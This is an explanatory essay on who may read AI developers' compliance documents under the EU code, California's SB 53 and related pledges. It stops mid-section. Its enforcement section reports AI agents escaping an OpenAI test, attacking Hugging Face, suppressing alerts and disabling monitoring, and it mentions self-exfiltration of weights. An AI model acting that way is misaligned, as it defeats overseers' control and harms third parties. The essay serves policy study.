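# Public reporting and access to compliance documents under voluntary AI safety codes: what disclosure can and cannot protect

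## What companies write down under the codes, and who may read it

A voluntary AI safety code is a set of safety commitments that an AI developer may choose to sign. Governments and independent experts have written several since 2023, and most of the large developers have signed at least one. A company that signs (a signatory) promises to look for severe dangers in its models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, to limit those dangers, and to keep monitoring a model once people are using it. The more demanding codes also require signatories to document this work. A signatory describes its general approach to identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks in a safety framework. It applies that framework to one model in a model report, which includes test results, safeguards and the reasons for release. It also keeps incident reports, technical records and notes of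 who decided what. A signatory's compliance documents are all the records that show whether it keeps its commitments.

Few outsiders read these documents in full. Regulators may see most of them, the public sees summaries, and anyone who wants more has to ask. People who study AI governance disagree about whether this is a good arrangement. Some want companies to publish by default, some prefer full, confidential reports to a regulator, and some would let anyone request the documents. Others care less about who reads the documents than about having independent outsiders check the work. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the documents contain.

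### Why companies sign

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 involves the most paperwork of the codes. A general-purpose AI model is one that people can use for many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, places duties on companies that supply such models, and the code is one way of meeting them. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance by other methods.

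That promise is limited, because the *Code of Practice*, drafted by Oliver, Bommasani, Peukert and colleagues (2025), states in its objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, could therefore find that a signatory that follows the code has still breached the Act. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show compliance in some other way. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but the Commission could only begin to enforce them a year later, and older models have until August 2027 to comply.

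Twenty-one companies are on the Commission's list of signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta is not on the list. Fewer than 21 companies will write a model report, because the safety chapter covers only models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones on the market. The chapter's chairs drafted it assuming that 5 to 15 providers would have those duties.

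### The other codes

Earlier codes involved much less paperwork than the EU code. In July 2023 seven companies committed at the White House to test their models before release and to report publicly on what the models could and could not do. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to be open about carrying them out, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for advanced AI in October 2023. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a reporting framework for that code, in which companies answer a common questionnaire and the OECD publishes the answers.

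Several shorter texts followed in 2026. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House, agreeing to internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, and outside audits (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). Their deadlines came later. CNA reports in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) that the companies will hire an external auditor by 31 December and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January 2027. These milestones mostly concern the companies' own boards, staff and auditors. In Paris on 9 November seven companies backed a text under which non-sensitive evaluation results would go into a public directory, though Libnanews notes in *International security of the AI* (2026) that the French presidency gave neither a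 timetable nor sanctions. The newest pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, dates from early December and consists of ten principles for responsible development, as LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

The American scheme for testing models before release differs from the others because outsiders cannot read even its rules, let alone the papers that companies write under them. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House has no plans to publish the framework it uses to vet models, and that only the companies that may take part know the details.

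Of all these texts the EU code goes furthest in spelling out, document by document, what a company writes and who receives it.

### One model's papers under the EU code

A signatory launching its most capable model yet in the EU must finish a safety framework at least two weeks before the launch. In it, the company defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of dangerous capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far, and explains the estimate. The AI Office gets unredacted access to the framework within five business days of the company's internal sign-off.

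The company must also assess its own framework at least every twelve months after launch and record any failure to follow it, with the reasons. An outsider checking whether the company keeps its promises would probably read that record first. But the duty to notify in Measure 1.4 covers only the framework and its updates. The *Code of Practice* contains no separate duty to send in the assessment, so the AI Office would have to ask for it.

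Measures 1.1 and 1.2 of the transparency chapter cover the Model Documentation, a technical file for which the drafters supply a form. According to the summary by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the form's headings include the licence, the model's architecture and size, its intended uses, how the company trained it and on what data, and how much computing power and energy it took. The form marks each item as intended for downstream companies, the AI Office or national authorities. The company sends nothing on the form to the AI Office unless the Office requests it. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and cover only items that are strictly necessary for the Office's task. The company keeps old versions until ten years after the model's launch. Providers of free and open-source models can skip this file, unless the model poses systemic risk.

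A downstream company builds the model into its own product, for instance software it sells to hospitals. It receives the items on the form that are meant for it, and it may ask for more if it needs the information to understand what the model can and cannot do or to meet its own duties under the Act. The signatory must answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, but may still protect trade secrets. The measure sets no deadline for answering journalists or researchers. Signatories are only "encouraged" to consider whether they can disclose some or all of the documentation to the public.

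The model report contains most of what a sceptic would want to know. Under Measure 7.1, the company describes the model, its training and its intended behaviour, and includes the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything). Under Measure 7.2, the company gives its reasons for going ahead. It justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable, and states the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It also explains how it reached the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

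Measure 7.3 covers the evidence. The company supplies every evaluation result relevant to the risks and explains how it ran and scored the tests. It also explains how hard it tried to draw out the model's full abilities, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. For each relevant evaluation, it adds at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs so that a reader can judge the scores independently. It describes its safeguards and their limitations, its security measures, and how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. Under Measure 7.4, the company also provides any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. If no outside evaluator took part, it must justify that.

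The information reported under Measure 7.5 is likely to be the most commercially sensitive. The company must report developments that change the overall risk picture, such as scaling laws that point to new ways of improving models and new architectures that make computation markedly more efficient. Either would be very valuable to a rival. Under Measure 7.7, the company must still give the AI Office the whole report. It may redact text only where national security laws that bind it require this, and not to protect commercial secrets. Article 78 of the AI Act protects the company by requiring the recipients to keep such information confidential.

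The report is due by launch day, but a company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report straight away. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and the developments under Measure 7.5, but need not include the test results. The public could therefore be using a model for about three weeks while the regulator has the company's argument that the model is safe but little of the evidence.

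After launch, the company must revise the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to think that its safety case has materially weakened, for example because of new uses of the model or a serious incident. If a change to the model calls for an update to the report, the company must finish the update before selling the changed version. For its most capable models, it sends a new report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

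Serious incidents have their own reports and much shorter deadlines. Under Measure 9.3 the time limit depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of secure storage;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights.

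The time limit for reporting starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. The company must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm. The first report covers the basic facts and the company's response, and the analysis of root causes can follow. The company updates the report at least every four weeks while the matter remains open and files a final version within 60 days of resolving it. It sends all of this to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The code does not require the company to publish any of it, even in summary. When the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026 (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), it was entitled to details that the public had no right to see.

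Finally, some records stay with the company until the AI Office asks for them. Under Measure 10.1, the company keeps, for at least ten years, detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how it fits into larger systems, its evaluations and its safeguards. The company must also be able to show its key decisions on risk and why it chose one method over another. How much of this the AI Office reads depends on how often it asks. It sent its first formal requests for information only in late August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

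Outside evaluators mainly examine the model rather than the company's compliance documents. Before launch, the company gives them what they need for their tests, which can include relevant training data, test sets and earlier results, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. After launch, under Measure 3.5, the company gives an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators may publish their findings, and the company cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

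### Measure 10.2, clause by clause

Public access to these documents depends on one paragraph of the *Code of Practice*, Measure 10.2. Signatories publish "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", a condition that covers both whether a company publishes and how much. The measure does not say who decides what is necessary, so in practice the company decides first and the AI Office can object afterwards.

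The rest of the code suggests that public versions of the reports do help in assessing risk, because it relies on outsiders in many places. Its suggested methods for post-market monitoring (tracking a model's use and effects after release) include dialogue with affected groups and support for independent research, and a company studying risk should also look at what is known about its competitors' models. Outsiders can hardly help to assess a risk they have read nothing about. Still, the wording leaves room for a reluctant company to argue that a public version adds nothing to the assessment because the AI Office already holds the full report. In California, by contrast, a statute requires large developers to publish their frameworks.

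The company then publishes "a summarised version" of the framework and the model report, and of later updates. The summary of a model report must include at least high-level descriptions of the safeguards and of the risk assessment's results. This minimum leaves out much of what the AI Office receives, such as the conditions under which the safety case would fail, the random samples, and the outside evaluators' reports. The measure sets no minimum for framework summaries and no deadline for publishing any summary. The AI Office's copy of the model report is due at launch, but a public summary that came out months later would not clearly break the measure.

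The company may remove material on two grounds. The first is to avoid undermining safety or security measures, since a precise account of which requests get past a filter would help people abuse the model. The second is to protect "sensitive commercial information", which the code's glossary does not define. The Seoul signatories had accepted a balancing test, under which a large enough benefit to society could outweigh commercial secrecy, but Measure 10.2 has no such test. The company also does not have to mark its cuts, so a reader may be unable to tell a short report from a heavily trimmed one.

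The last part of the measure exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, under three conditions. First, the company must foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. Third, there must be no good reason, such as a known difference between the two models, to expect the new one to be materially more dangerous. If a model meets these conditions, the company need not publish a summary of its report. If all of the company's models meet them, it need not publish a summary of its framework either.

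This exemption makes sense for a cheaper, weaker version of a flagship model, since the flagship's summary should cover the important points. It is harder to defend when the reference model is old. Any model that was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference, provided the company knows it well enough and has no other grounds to think its risks unacceptable, and such a model may never have had a report under the code. AI has advanced so much since then that this route now mainly helps models well behind the frontier. The same status also releases the company from having to bring in independent external evaluators before launch and give them free access afterwards, so the AI Office may be the only outside reader of the company's documents on an exempt model.

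### Trade secrets and "sensitive commercial information"

The phrase in Measure 10.2 sounds like a reference to trade secrets, but the two are different. EU law has had a definition of a trade secret since the Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, and information has to pass all three parts of it:

1. It is secret, in the sense that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get at it. A precise combination of individually known facts can qualify.
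2. It has commercial value because it is secret.
3. The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps, under the circumstances, to keep it secret.

An unpublished training method that saves a company millions would normally pass the directive's three-part test. The bare fact that a company tests for cyberattack skills, as its competitors openly do, fails the first part. A bad test result is harder to classify. The company may regard it as commercially sensitive because customers might leave, but it is much less clear whether the result has value *because it is secret*, as the directive requires. Under Measure 10.2, the company can remove anything that counts as sensitive commercial information without showing that it would pass the test.

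The definition also helps explain why the drafters could be so strict in Measure 7.7 and so lenient in Measure 10.2. A company can give a document to a regulator under a duty of confidence and still keep it secret, but once the company publishes that document on its website, the contents can never again meet the first part of the definition.

### The code on AI-generated content

A second EU code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), appeared in June 2026. It covers watermarks, labels and deepfakes, and it balances documentation and practice differently from the general-purpose code. It also has far more signatories than that code. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 on 18 November, including Meta, which did not sign the earlier code. The paperwork matters because the Commission intends to focus enforcement for signatories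 on whether they adhere to the code.

Companies that supply AI systems have to document a "compliance process", a high-level description of how they have carried out each measure. A law firm's summary of the December 2025 draft, on Mondaq, referred to internal compliance frameworks, a term the final text does not use. Under Measure 4.2, the companies test their marking and detection tools in realistic conditions before launch and regularly afterwards. They monitor well-founded reports of shortcomings from staff or outsiders and correct them. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they "test and report on" performance using internal benchmarks and industry practice.

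The code does not specify to whom the companies report. Measure 4.4 entitles market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that police products on sale, to see the compliance description and to try out the tools if they give reasons for the request. The measure does not list the test results, but another passage makes internal testing subject to those authorities' review. They can therefore presumably obtain the results too, under the same confidentiality article as before, but the public has no right to them.

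Signatories must offer a free detection tool wherever the general public may come across AI-generated content, and researchers, journalists and civil society groups can use it without a volume limit. For watermarks in plain text, which are less reliable, companies may restrict the tool to verified experts. A researcher can therefore crop a thousand AI-made images, run them through the detector and count the failures without reading the company's file. Measure 10.2 of the general-purpose code offers the public nothing comparable.

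Organisations that merely use AI to make deepfakes or articles on public matters have lighter duties. They document how they label such content, look into well-founded complaints about missing labels, and cooperate with the authorities. Publishing information about their labels is optional.

### Who may read what

The table covers both codes. Its last column depends on EU access-to-documents law, which lets people request only documents that a public body holds, so they cannot use it to get a document that no authority has obtained from the company. Even when an authority holds the document, it may refuse the request.

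| Document | Public | Downstream company | Regulator | Outside evaluator | Person making an access request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation | No duty to publish | Items meant for it; necessary extras within 14 days | AI Office, on request | Whatever the tests require | Only if the AI Office has obtained it |
| Safety framework | Summary, if necessary for assessing or mitigating risk | Same summary | AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of sign-off | Same summary | May ask the AI Office |
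| Model report | Summary, on the same condition; none for "similarly safe or safer" models | Same summary | AI Office, by launch or up to 15 business days later; redactions only under national security law | Same summary, its own findings, and whatever the tests require | May ask the AI Office |
| Incident reports | No duty to publish | No stated right | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities; first report within 2 to 15 days | No stated right | May ask the authority that holds them |
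| Records under Measure 10.1 | No duty to publish | No stated right | AI Office, on request | Earlier test results, where appropriate | Only if the AI Office has obtained them |
| AI-generated content code: compliance description | No duty to publish | No stated right | Market surveillance authorities, on reasoned request | No stated right | Only if an authority has obtained it |
| AI-generated content code: test results | No duty to publish, but a free detection tool | May rely on its supplier's results | Open to review by market surveillance authorities | Only if the company involves it in testing | Only if an authority has obtained them |

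## The case for publishing by default

Under Measure 10.2 of the EU code, a company publishes a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce risk. Supporters of publication by default would instead have a company publish its safety framework and the main findings of its model reports, and give a reason for anything it held back.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) gives the fullest argument for this view. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, led the work. The report took no position on particular bills, but about three months after its release California enacted SB 53, a less demanding law than SB 1047 that was meant to carry out the report's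 recommendations.

### Why the public and not only the regulator

Developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do, but they also earn money from selling them, and governments have few people to look for problems. Bommasani and colleagues observe that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice that a technology is causing harm, and conclude that policy should often put publication ahead of disclosure to a smaller circle. They accept that some information should go only to a government agency or a certified auditor.

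The main historical example is tobacco. The companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet in 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. When the United States first required a warning on cigarette packets, in 1966, the companies lobbied for a single mild line and got it. Lawsuits eventually exposed the internal research, and a settlement in 1998 cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. In the oil industry, researchers at ExxonMobil similarly modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative.

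The history of tobacco only partly supports the case for publication. Independent studies linking smoking to lung cancer were in print by the 1950s, but the industry's campaign weakened their effect. The industry's hidden files seem to have mattered most in court, as evidence of what the companies had known. Bommasani and colleagues similarly conclude that transparency is necessary but insufficient, and their motto is "trust but verify". Developers should disclose what they know, and independent outsiders should be able to check it.

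They also think that publication would harm companies less than the companies fear. Most of the documents already exist for internal use. Publishing facts that competitors already know does little harm, and companies can give commercially sensitive facts to the government in confidence. A general description of a risk gives an attacker little help, while details of a specific weakness should go first to the people who can fix it. They strongly believe that the industry is so young that it could become more open without giving up much security or profit, but they do not measure these losses.

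### Four ways publication could protect people

A court or regulator can enforce a published promise. If a company tells customers that it tests dangerous models under strict supervision and then doesn't, a state can sue it for misleading them, even without a special AI law. The Florida Attorney General has already used general consumer-protection law in this way, accusing OpenAI of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. This works only if the promise is precise enough for a judge to tell whether the company broke it, and if breaking it carries a penalty. Someone must also find out what the company did, which is usually the hard part because the published document contains only the promise.

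Outside experts can find errors. A biologist reading about a test for weapons knowledge might notice that it left out the most difficult step. Bommasani and colleagues point out that thousands of people are willing to look for flaws in AI models, many more than any company employs, and that they have more varied backgrounds and no commercial ties to the developer. But these experts need to know how the company ran its tests, and they need access to the model and permission to run their own. Companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who demonstrates a flaw risks a ban or even a lawsuit. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who test models in the public interest. The findings must also reach everyone who can act on them, because a trick that defeats one model's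 safeguards often works on other companies' models.

If several companies publish the same facts, readers can compare them. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 developers on their openness, and they averaged only 31% on openness about how they reduce risks. Bommasani and colleagues hope for a "race to the top", in which a company with weak safeguards would stand out and attract scrutiny. This requires companies to use common headings and measures and to publish their reports at about the same time. If two companies each rate a model's hacking ability as "high" but define "high" differently, readers learn very little about which model is more dangerous. The comparison must also matter enough to customers, investors or regulators for a company to mind coming last.

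Buyers and workers can act on what they read. A government department choosing an AI supplier could reject the one with the thinner safety record if it can understand the documents, reads them before signing, and has another supplier available. Individual customers have much less power. As Bommasani and colleagues concede, people can't opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole, so someone who picks the safest chatbot is still exposed to an attack carried out with a different one.

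Workers are better placed than any outside reader to check whether a company follows its published framework, because they see what happens in the office. They need protection if they speak up, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that many whistleblower laws protect only people who report violations of the law. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be violating any law.

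### How SB 53 hardens a voluntary document

California responded by making companies' own policies binding. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some developers' reporting was too patchy to protect the public. The law therefore requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A company still chooses most of what it promises, but breaking those promises is now illegal. This also narrows the whistleblower gap, because the law protects covered employees from retaliation if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company.

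The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later rounds of training. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue test exempts start-ups from those duties, but the computing test is less reliable, since a company with more efficient methods could build an equally capable model without reaching the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues had advised lawmakers to make such thresholds adjustable.

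A large developer's framework must cover ten topics. Among them are:

- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what the company does when a model reaches them;
- the use of outside assessors;
- security against theft of unreleased models;
- the response to serious incidents;
- the risks from models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

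"Catastrophic risk" here covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The company reviews the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days, so it can't drop a commitment without telling the public.

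SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report for each new or substantially changed frontier model by the day of release. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. Unlike the EU code, SB 53 sets a deadline for these summaries and requires them unconditionally.

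The law also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers claims that they are following their frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

Companies may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore usually tell that something is missing, and investigators can ask for the original. The exemption for trade secrets is also narrower than the EU code's exemption for "sensitive commercial information".

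However, these rules allow a company to leave an awkward result out of its transparency report without explaining why. The report needs to contain only summaries of the risk assessments, and leaving a result out of a summary does not count as a redaction, which the company would have to explain. The ban on misleading statements would help only if the omission made the summary as a whole misleading. The rules may also create a difficulty for companies. Martinez points out that the right to redact covers only published documents, while developers often hold other firms' information under confidentiality agreements.

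The public can read how a company plans to handle an accident, but sees much less once something has gone wrong. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office a summary, by default every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. The public cannot obtain any of these reports through the state's public records law. The state may share the incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and suitable state agencies, but officials must consider the risks of disclosing trade secrets, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, explains.

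The Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. The maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. In its analysis of the bill, the California Legislature called the approach "very light-touch".

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. On the terms announced then, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with California's usual 15 days. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The Act is due to take effect on 1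 January 2027, so it is still untested.

### Enforcement so far

California has apparently not fined anyone under SB 53 yet. The first public accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's published framework required for models with high hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this and said the model's safety report had clarified ambiguous wording in the framework. State officials would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Publication let a small group with no inside access check the model against OpenAI's commitments, but the group could not compel an answer, and the framework's loose wording gave the company a defence.

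The much larger case began in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, saying that "facts already in the public record" suggested it might have broken state and federal law (City & State PA, 2026). In the letter, which the Pennsylvania Attorney General (2026) released, they also demanded information missing from the public record, including material on the unreleased model, the internal investigation and any earlier break-ins.

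California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state could in principle raise a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful practice. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants a court order, repayment of profits and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. No court has ruled on the claims.

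The state's suit rests partly on the allegation that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly saying that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state also uses OpenAI's later disclosures against it, including an October report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

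Other parts of the case depend on information that OpenAI had not published. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly. The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The state complains that, even with subpoenas, it has received little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replies that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out for something every major AI lab has faced.

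SB 53 might not have required a report on the Hugging Face attack, even to the state. Under the law, a critical safety incident normally involves death, injury or catastrophic damage. The one exception is when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone may not qualify. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that developers have often disclosed such break-outs weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. In September OpenAI adopted its own policy of disclosing incidents even when their significance is uncertain.

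Private plaintiffs have less information to work with than a state. On 12 November four nonprofits sued five AI companies under the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with several incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, citing press reports in its footnotes.

### Publishing to look safe

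Critics of transparency rules worry that companies will publish long, reassuring documents without changing their practices, which some scholars call "transparency washing". Companies may also have their own reasons to support disclosure laws. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat companies that signed the EU code as complying with state requirements, which would have left the public with the code's conditional summaries. A year later, a month after the Hugging Face attack, it said SB 53 should go further. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors and help the company present itself as an advocate of safe AI.

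Bommasani and colleagues reply that publication is the best protection against empty disclosure, because journalists, researchers and civil society groups can use what companies publish to hold them to account. They add that governments should plan in advance how they will analyse the information and act on it. The argument for publication is persuasive where outsiders can test a claim themselves, as with a safeguard on a public chatbot, but much less so for claims about what happens inside a company. OpenAI says it learned that its agents had escaped only when Hugging Face told it, days later, and no reader of its safety documents could have known sooner. Even so, the state can now accuse OpenAI of deception because the company made public assurances, and a company that had said nothing would be harder to sue on that ground.

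### Promising less

Making promises enforceable gives companies a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a developer writes the framework the state will hold it to, and its lawyers will probably prefer "appropriate safeguards" to a specific test with a passing score. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how useful ambiguity can be to a company, but one case can't show that frameworks are getting vaguer.

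SB 53 limits this in two ways. A company must address all ten topics, and it must publicly justify material changes, so critics can see when it weakens an existing promise. But the law doesn't say how strict or precise the promises must be, so a company can write a vague framework from the start and have nothing to weaken later. American free-speech law may make it difficult to demand more. Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold compulsory disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" than highly subjective ones. A state may therefore find it easier to require test scores than a company's reasons for thinking its model is safe enough to release, though those reasons are often what critics most want to read.

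The EU code's measurable risk tiers could supply some of the missing precision. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws on both the code and SB 53 and marks the source of each passage. A company that published a framework like this would make fairly specific promises to the AI Office, and California could hold it to them. A more cautious company might write a detailed framework for the AI Office and a vaguer one for its website, and argue that SB 53 binds it only to the published one.

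## The case for reporting in confidence to a regulator

Supporters of confidential reporting want companies to give their full compliance documents to a regulator that can act on them and must keep them secret. A company that writes a detailed framework for the AI Office and a vaguer one for its website is doing roughly what they recommend. If a company publishes a weakness in its safeguards, rivals and attackers can read about it too. Supporters also expect companies to write more frankly for a reader who can't pass the document on, and they worry that people without training will misread raw test results.

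### What companies wanted from the EU code

Companies made this case in their comments on drafts of the code. Several model providers jointly responded to the second draft with the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. Its pages are marked "confidential", but anyone can read it in the German parliament's lobby register.

The providers argued that some details they would have to document, such as a model's exact size and each stage of the training process, were trade secrets. They preferred to place a model in a broad size band. They also saw a security risk in revealing where they store a model's weights. They wanted to stop outside evaluators from publishing their results, because publication "could disincentivize necessary cooperation". *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, another industry paper, warned of "information hazards", facts that people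 could use to cause harm. ACT (2024), a trade association, had asked for more clarity on intellectual property when it commented on the first draft.

Both papers on the second draft raised the problem that readers could misinterpret published figures. Their main example was the computing power a model uses once it is in service. Companies don't measure this in a standard way, so a reader who compared two companies' figures could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Readers could also misinterpret scores on safety tests, which depend on how hard the testers tried. But a common method of measurement would help more than secrecy would, since a regulator can't compare figures that companies calculate differently either.

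Much of the paperwork the providers objected to was meant for the AI Office and downstream companies, and the public would never have seen it. The joint paper proposed replacing the description of all tests and their results with "a general statement explaining any testing". That weakens the case for confidentiality, because a regulator that receives only a general statement knows little more than the public does. The final code is closer to the principle of reporting in confidence than the providers' proposal was, because it requires companies with the most advanced models to give the AI Office every relevant evaluation result.

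### What changed between the drafts

The final code matches some of the providers' other requests. Under the second draft, companies would have checked every six months whether they were following their own frameworks. The providers wanted to drop this check or make it annual, and it is annual in the final code. But the code still lets outside evaluators publish.

The wording on what companies themselves publish narrowed between the third draft and the final text. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) would have had signatories publish information "relevant to the public understanding of systemic risks" where this was necessary for assessing and mitigating those risks. The final Measure 10.2 keeps the necessity test but doesn't mention public understanding. It also replaces the open-ended "information" with summaries of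 two documents, and "where" with the stricter "if and insofar as".

One small change, however, widened the publication requirement. The third draft required publication where necessary for "assessment and mitigation", while the final text requires it where necessary for either purpose. The draft also left the extent and conditions of publication to a separate measure, so its commitment alone doesn't determine how much companies would have had to disclose.

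The drafts don't show whose comments led to the narrower wording, so it can't simply be credited to the companies' lobbying. The joint paper had called for the removal of any public-transparency duties without "tangible safety benefits", and the third draft still contained a broad commitment. The drafters had received 336 submissions on the second draft, and they invited further comments from industry, academia and civil society before writing the final one.

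### How the AI Office must keep secrets

Article 78 of the AI Act is the legal basis for trusting the regulator with full documents. It requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code, as well as investigations and national security. They may request only the data they strictly need, and they must secure it against intruders and delete it when they no longer need it.

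The article has limits. It keeps the exceptions in the Trade Secrets Directive, such as the one for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest, and it allows authorities to exchange information and issue warnings. It also protects certain kinds of information rather than whole documents, so the AI Office seems free to announce, for example, that a company delivered its model report late.

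Companies send their frameworks, model reports and incident reports through EU SEND, a platform that the European Commission says keeps them confidential and intact. Once the Commission opens formal proceedings, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets more detailed rules. The Commission can then require a company to justify each claim of secrecy, supply a redacted version and briefly describe every cut. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. The company has a week to object, and the Commission can overrule the objection in a reasoned decision. Companies don't have to meet these requirements when they publish summaries under Measure 10.2.

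### What the AI Office can demand

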